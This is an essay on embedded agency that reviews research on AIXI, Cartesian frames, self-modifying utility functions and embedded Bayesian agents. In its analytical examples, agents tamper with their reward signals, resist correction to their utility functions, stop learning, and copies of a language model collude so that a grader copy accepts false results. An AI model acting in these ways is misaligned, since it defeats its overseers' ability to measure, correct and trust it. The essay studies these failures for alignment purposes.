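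In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call an agent *dualistic* if it stands outside its environment. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can in principle hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy, by contrast, is an *embedded agent*. She is inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world, and she can reason about and alter herself.

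### Four problems for embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant group the difficulties under decision theory, world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, though they stress that the four overlap.

*Decision theory* concerns how to choose. Alexei can treat the result as a function of his action and pick the action with the best result. Emmy's action is a fact about her world, and she may already know what it will be. If she does, she can't use ordinary probability to work out what would happen if she did something else. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. For an action she is certain not to take, that is 0/0, which is undefined.

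An agent that is part of its environment can choose badly even when its performance measure is simple and correct. Suppose an agent can take a $5 or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would earn more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. According to *Löb's theorem*, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then one can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

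*World-models* are a problem because an embedded agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it, so all its hypotheses are wrong to some extent. It can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but it may estimate hidden quantities poorly, and the performance measure may depend on one of them. The agent may also learn a better model in which the thing it values no longer appears, which researchers call an *ontological crisis*. For example, a cleaner that came to model the room as particles would have to work out which arrangements of particles count as a clean floor.

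*Robust delegation* is the problem of passing an agent's goals on to a more capable successor, such as a machine that people build or the agent's own future self. The successor needs what Demski and Garrabrant call a *stable pointer* to its predecessor's values, a reference that doesn't encourage it to tamper with those values. For example, an agent whose objective is to satisfy people's preferences could make its job easier by giving them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. The people whose preferences define the measure are part of the environment, as are the human raters of a coding agent.

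*Subsystem alignment* concerns boundaries inside the agent. Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, its easiest way to do well may be to fool the first. This is the same problem as the cleaner covering its camera, except that the cleaner and the camera are now parts of one agent.

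Such a conflict can arise unintentionally. A process that searches for successful programs may find one that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the goal of the search. Evolution, for example, favours organisms that reproduce, but it produced people who want many other things.

Testing can't fully rule this out. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, and a dangerous one prints 1 for a long time and then prints 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function. An evaluator who can't understand the code therefore has no general way to calculate how many 1s would show that a program is safe.

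### What AIXI leaves out

No computer program that AIXI considers as a possible environment contains the machine that selects AIXI's actions, because no ordinary program can calculate exactly what AIXI will do. AIXI also plans as if it will keep choosing the best action at every later step.

Suppose AIXI controls a vacuum cleaner that earns an average of 1.8 points a step, with 500 steps left. Its owner offers 5 points for washing the circuit board. The water would damage the board, which would then send the command "do nothing" at every step. If AIXI expects the room to respond to its commands as before, it will expect to earn the 5 points plus 900 more from cleaning, even though it would do no cleaning after the wash.

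AIXI can consider a program in which the rewards stop once the board gets wet, and would avoid the water if its experience favoured that program. But it can't recognise that the board selects its actions and infer the danger from that. Nor can it learn from getting the board wet, because it would no longer be working. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent unaware that something could alter its computer or memory may behave very riskily. They add that AIXI can't, even in principle, predict a helpful change to its own program, such as an update that lets it use a new sensor.

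Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct repair in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this repair would fail. Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence produced by the same rules. Its hypotheses predict both its own actions and its observations, and those that predict its actions well gain weight.

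They test this on a simple world in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same number back as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the next reward, and the probability it gives to the whole correct sequence of rewards falls towards 0. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the copying world always predicts the reward correctly. If ordinary AIXI starts by giving that world a weight of 1 in 1,000, the probability it gives to the correct sequence never falls below 1 in 1,000.

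Joint AIXI's difficulty comes from programs that stop producing output, which can make its probabilities for the next reward add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the right reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and the rest to the sequence stopping. Rescaling the two reward probabilities to add up to 1 raises the right one to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They think the result probably won't extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

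The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but Joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce such a sequence of actions. The theorems also concern learning to predict percepts, so they do not show whether an agent of this kind would wash its own circuit board.

Wyeth and Hutter favour another approach, which uses a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can include itself and other agents like it among its hypotheses. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power, which no physical agent has.

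### When the environment computes the agent

Orseau and Ring depart much further from AIXI. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's program and memory while a separate machine runs the program. They then remove the separate machine, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. What remains of the agent is the content of some part of the world at each step, which they write as π₁, π₂ and so on. The value of a history up to step t − 1 is

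V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The terms are:

- π₁ is the program the designer installs, and πₜ is what the environment has turned it into by step t.
- ρ is the designer's best model of the universe. It gives the probability of each possible πₜ, and the sum runs over all of them.
- u scores the history so far with a number from 0 to 1.
- γₜ is the weight given to step t.

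The best agent is the initial program with the highest value V(π₁) among those no longer than a fixed number of bits. That limit applies only at the start, because the environment may later give the agent more or less memory.

The formula contains no separate actions, observations or rewards. The designer draws a boundary once, around the bits of the first program. After that, the boundary may blur or disappear, and πₜ is the part of the world that the measure covers. The designer can even define πₜ to include the whole world.

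The measure u belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it, just as the three-line vacuum program contains no reference to points. Orseau and Ring conclude that the only real choice is the programmers' choice of the initial program, although they acknowledge that the programmers are also part of the environment.

They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and the measure gives 1 for each step that the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. Suppose the heart survives each step with probability 0.9 under one initial program and 0.95 under another that dodges gliders. The hearts will survive for an average of 9 and 19 steps respectively, so the designer should choose the second program. It doesn't matter if the heart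 drifts away from its original cells.

When an agent's code is part of its environment, the environment can also reward that agent less than others. For any reinforcement-learning agent, Orseau and Ring can define an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

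Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside. The outside viewpoint has moved from the agent to whoever calculates V. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework may capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is useful. Orseau and Ring themselves say that people know far too little about ρ, and that hiding the interaction between agent and world may be a step backward for specialised AI.

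The framework also doesn't explain how the best program should reason about its own future. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this question. In one model based on formal logic, they found that an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment may put off an important task forever, because at each step it trusts a later version to do it.

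### Dividing the same world in different ways

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) keeps the boundary between agent and environment but allows it to be redrawn. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. It can be written as a matrix, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting worlds as entries.

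Suppose a program can clean a floor or rest, and the counter that scores it can be honest or stuck on full marks:

| | Counter honest | Counter stuck |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | Clean floor, full marks | Clean floor, full marks |
| **Rest** | Dirty floor, no marks | Dirty floor, full marks |

An agent can *ensure* a result if one of its options produces that result whatever the environment does. The program can ensure a clean floor and full marks by cleaning, but it can't ensure full marks while leaving the floor dirty, because resting earns full marks only if the counter happens to be stuck.

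If the designer counts the counter as part of the agent, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *internalizing*, the agent has four options, one for each entry in the matrix, and the environment has only one. The possible worlds haven't changed, but the agent can now ensure a full score while the floor is dirty. The designer could also treat the counter as the agent and the program as its environment, which swaps the rows and columns.

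| What counts as the agent | Can it ensure a clean floor? | Can it ensure full marks? | Can it ensure full marks on a dirty floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | Yes | Yes | No |
| The program and the counter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The counter | No | Yes | No |

The framework also has two ways of limiting the combined agent. *Externalizing* the counter redraws the boundary so that the counter is part of the environment again. All four worlds are still possible, so the program may still get full marks for a dirty floor if something else jams the counter. *Committing* removes some of the agent's options. If it removes both options in which the counter is stuck, only the worlds in the left-hand column remain, and the marks always match the floor.

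*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a Cartesian frame as a way of dividing the world into agent and environment, even though the agent is still part of that world. Each frame assumes that the agent can freely choose any row of a matrix, and nothing in the matrix determines which frame is right. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work, so their framework can't yet represent an agent maximising its expected score.

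### When an agent keeps its utility function

An embedded agent might be able to change the utility function it maximises. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when a rational agent would do so. In their model, an agent can act on the world and replace its utility function in the same step.

One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Instead of a move, it can submit a command that makes its utility function always return 1, the maximum. Suppose that normal play is worth an average of 0.5 a step by the original function. After the change, the program would have no reason to play well, and its moves would be worth only 0.1. With a discount rate of 0.9, and assuming that it can still make one good move as it changes the function, three kinds of agent would value the options like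 this:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the function | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hedonistic* | By the function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| *Ignorant* | By its present function, as if its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| *Realistic* | By its present function, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 5 | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value by making its utility function return the maximum. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent only changes itself in ways that keep it acting optimally by its original utility function. For example, it can accept a faster version of its program. The designer doesn't have to penalize self-modification in such an agent.

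The ignorant and realistic agents correspond, respectively, to the ignoring and considering agents that plan with their present reward function. Everitt and colleagues say that agents designed on the dualistic assumption are typically ignorant. The cleaner that washes its own circuit board makes the same mistake, because it assumes it will keep choosing well.

Like a considering agent, a realistic agent resists correction. If its designer meant its utility function to improve with experience, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, since trying actions that seem worse lowers its expected utility.

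An agent may lose other kinds of restraint in the same way. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction of a set of trusted actions, instead of always taking the best one. This limits the harm from errors in the measure. If the measure overrates the trusted actions by at most 0.02 points on average, it overrates an action picked from the top 10 percent by at most 0.2 points on average. But Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

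The theorem about realistic agents also doesn't cover false inputs. The chess program could leave its utility function alone and alter the software that reports who won. The model assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do and that nobody else can change its utility function. An embedded agent might not know this, and its environment could change its utility function.

### Agents that predict their own actions

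*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies embedded agency to worlds with several learning agents. To predict another agent, an agent must account for the other's predictions about it, so it needs a model of itself. The paper's *embedded Bayesian agents* have beliefs about whole *universes*, each containing the agent and its environment. They predict their own actions as well as their observations, and learn about themselves by observing what they do.

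An agent that is part of its environment can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two copies of an AI agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a copy 2 more points if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. Under classical game theory, each copy should defect, although both would do better if they cooperated.

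An embedded Bayesian agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the other agent will choose. If p is the probability that the other makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 3p, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better whenever p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Exact copies in identical situations will make the same choice, so p is 1 and the agent cooperates.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *evidential decision theory*. *Causal decision theory* considers only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting. Demski and Garrabrant connect the disagreement to the boundary between agent and environment, because an agent that counts its copies as part of itself may think it controls what they do.

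Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximately stable behaviour in which each agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The proof requires each agent to give some probability to the true universe from the start. To meet this condition, the researchers use reflective oracles to construct ideal agents that consider every computable universe and favour simpler ones. A universe with similar agents takes less code to describe than one with unrelated agents, so these ideal agents tend to expect others to resemble them.

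Designers don't always want this kind of cooperation. Suppose one copy of a language model grades another copy's work. If each expects the other to choose as it does, an agent that submits a false result has some reason to expect the grader to accept it. Even if the agent had no causal control over the grader, its own decision would still be evidence about the score.

### Whether the separate agent is a good enough approximation

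Orseau and Ring themselves call the separation of agent and environment quite successful as a working hypothesis. This separation gives a designer definite actions to train and results to measure. Wyeth and Hutter think Hutter was right to base his theory on a separate agent, because they found it so difficult to prove anything about joint AIXI.

A designer can also prevent many failures by describing the environment more fully. Before the July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI could have described everything its package service could reach. A designer who knows that water ruins circuit boards can teach a dualistic cleaner that a wet board leads to low rewards.

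Demski and Garrabrant argue that dualism is an approximation that is especially likely to break down as AI systems become smarter. They worry that developers may build very powerful systems while relying on confused ideas about what an agent is, though they don't predict that a particular system will fail because it reasons badly about hypothetical choices. More concretely, Everitt and colleagues expect trouble because a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover how to modify itself.

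A good average score is weak evidence that the approximation is safe. The vacuum cleaner could make thousands of good decisions before it has a chance to wash its circuit board, and that one mistake would end its useful life. If the mistake changed its goals instead of stopping it, the cleaner might resist repair.

The theorems about AIXI and self-modification describe idealised agents, so they don't show how capable a real system must be before these problems matter. But a designer can ask whether an agent's actions can affect whatever selects its later actions. If the cleaner's board is sealed and nobody retrains the cleaner, the designer loses little by treating agent and environment as separate. This is harder to justify for a language-model agent in training, because its rewarded actions change its weights, and the notes it leaves in shared files can influence what it and its copies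 do next.
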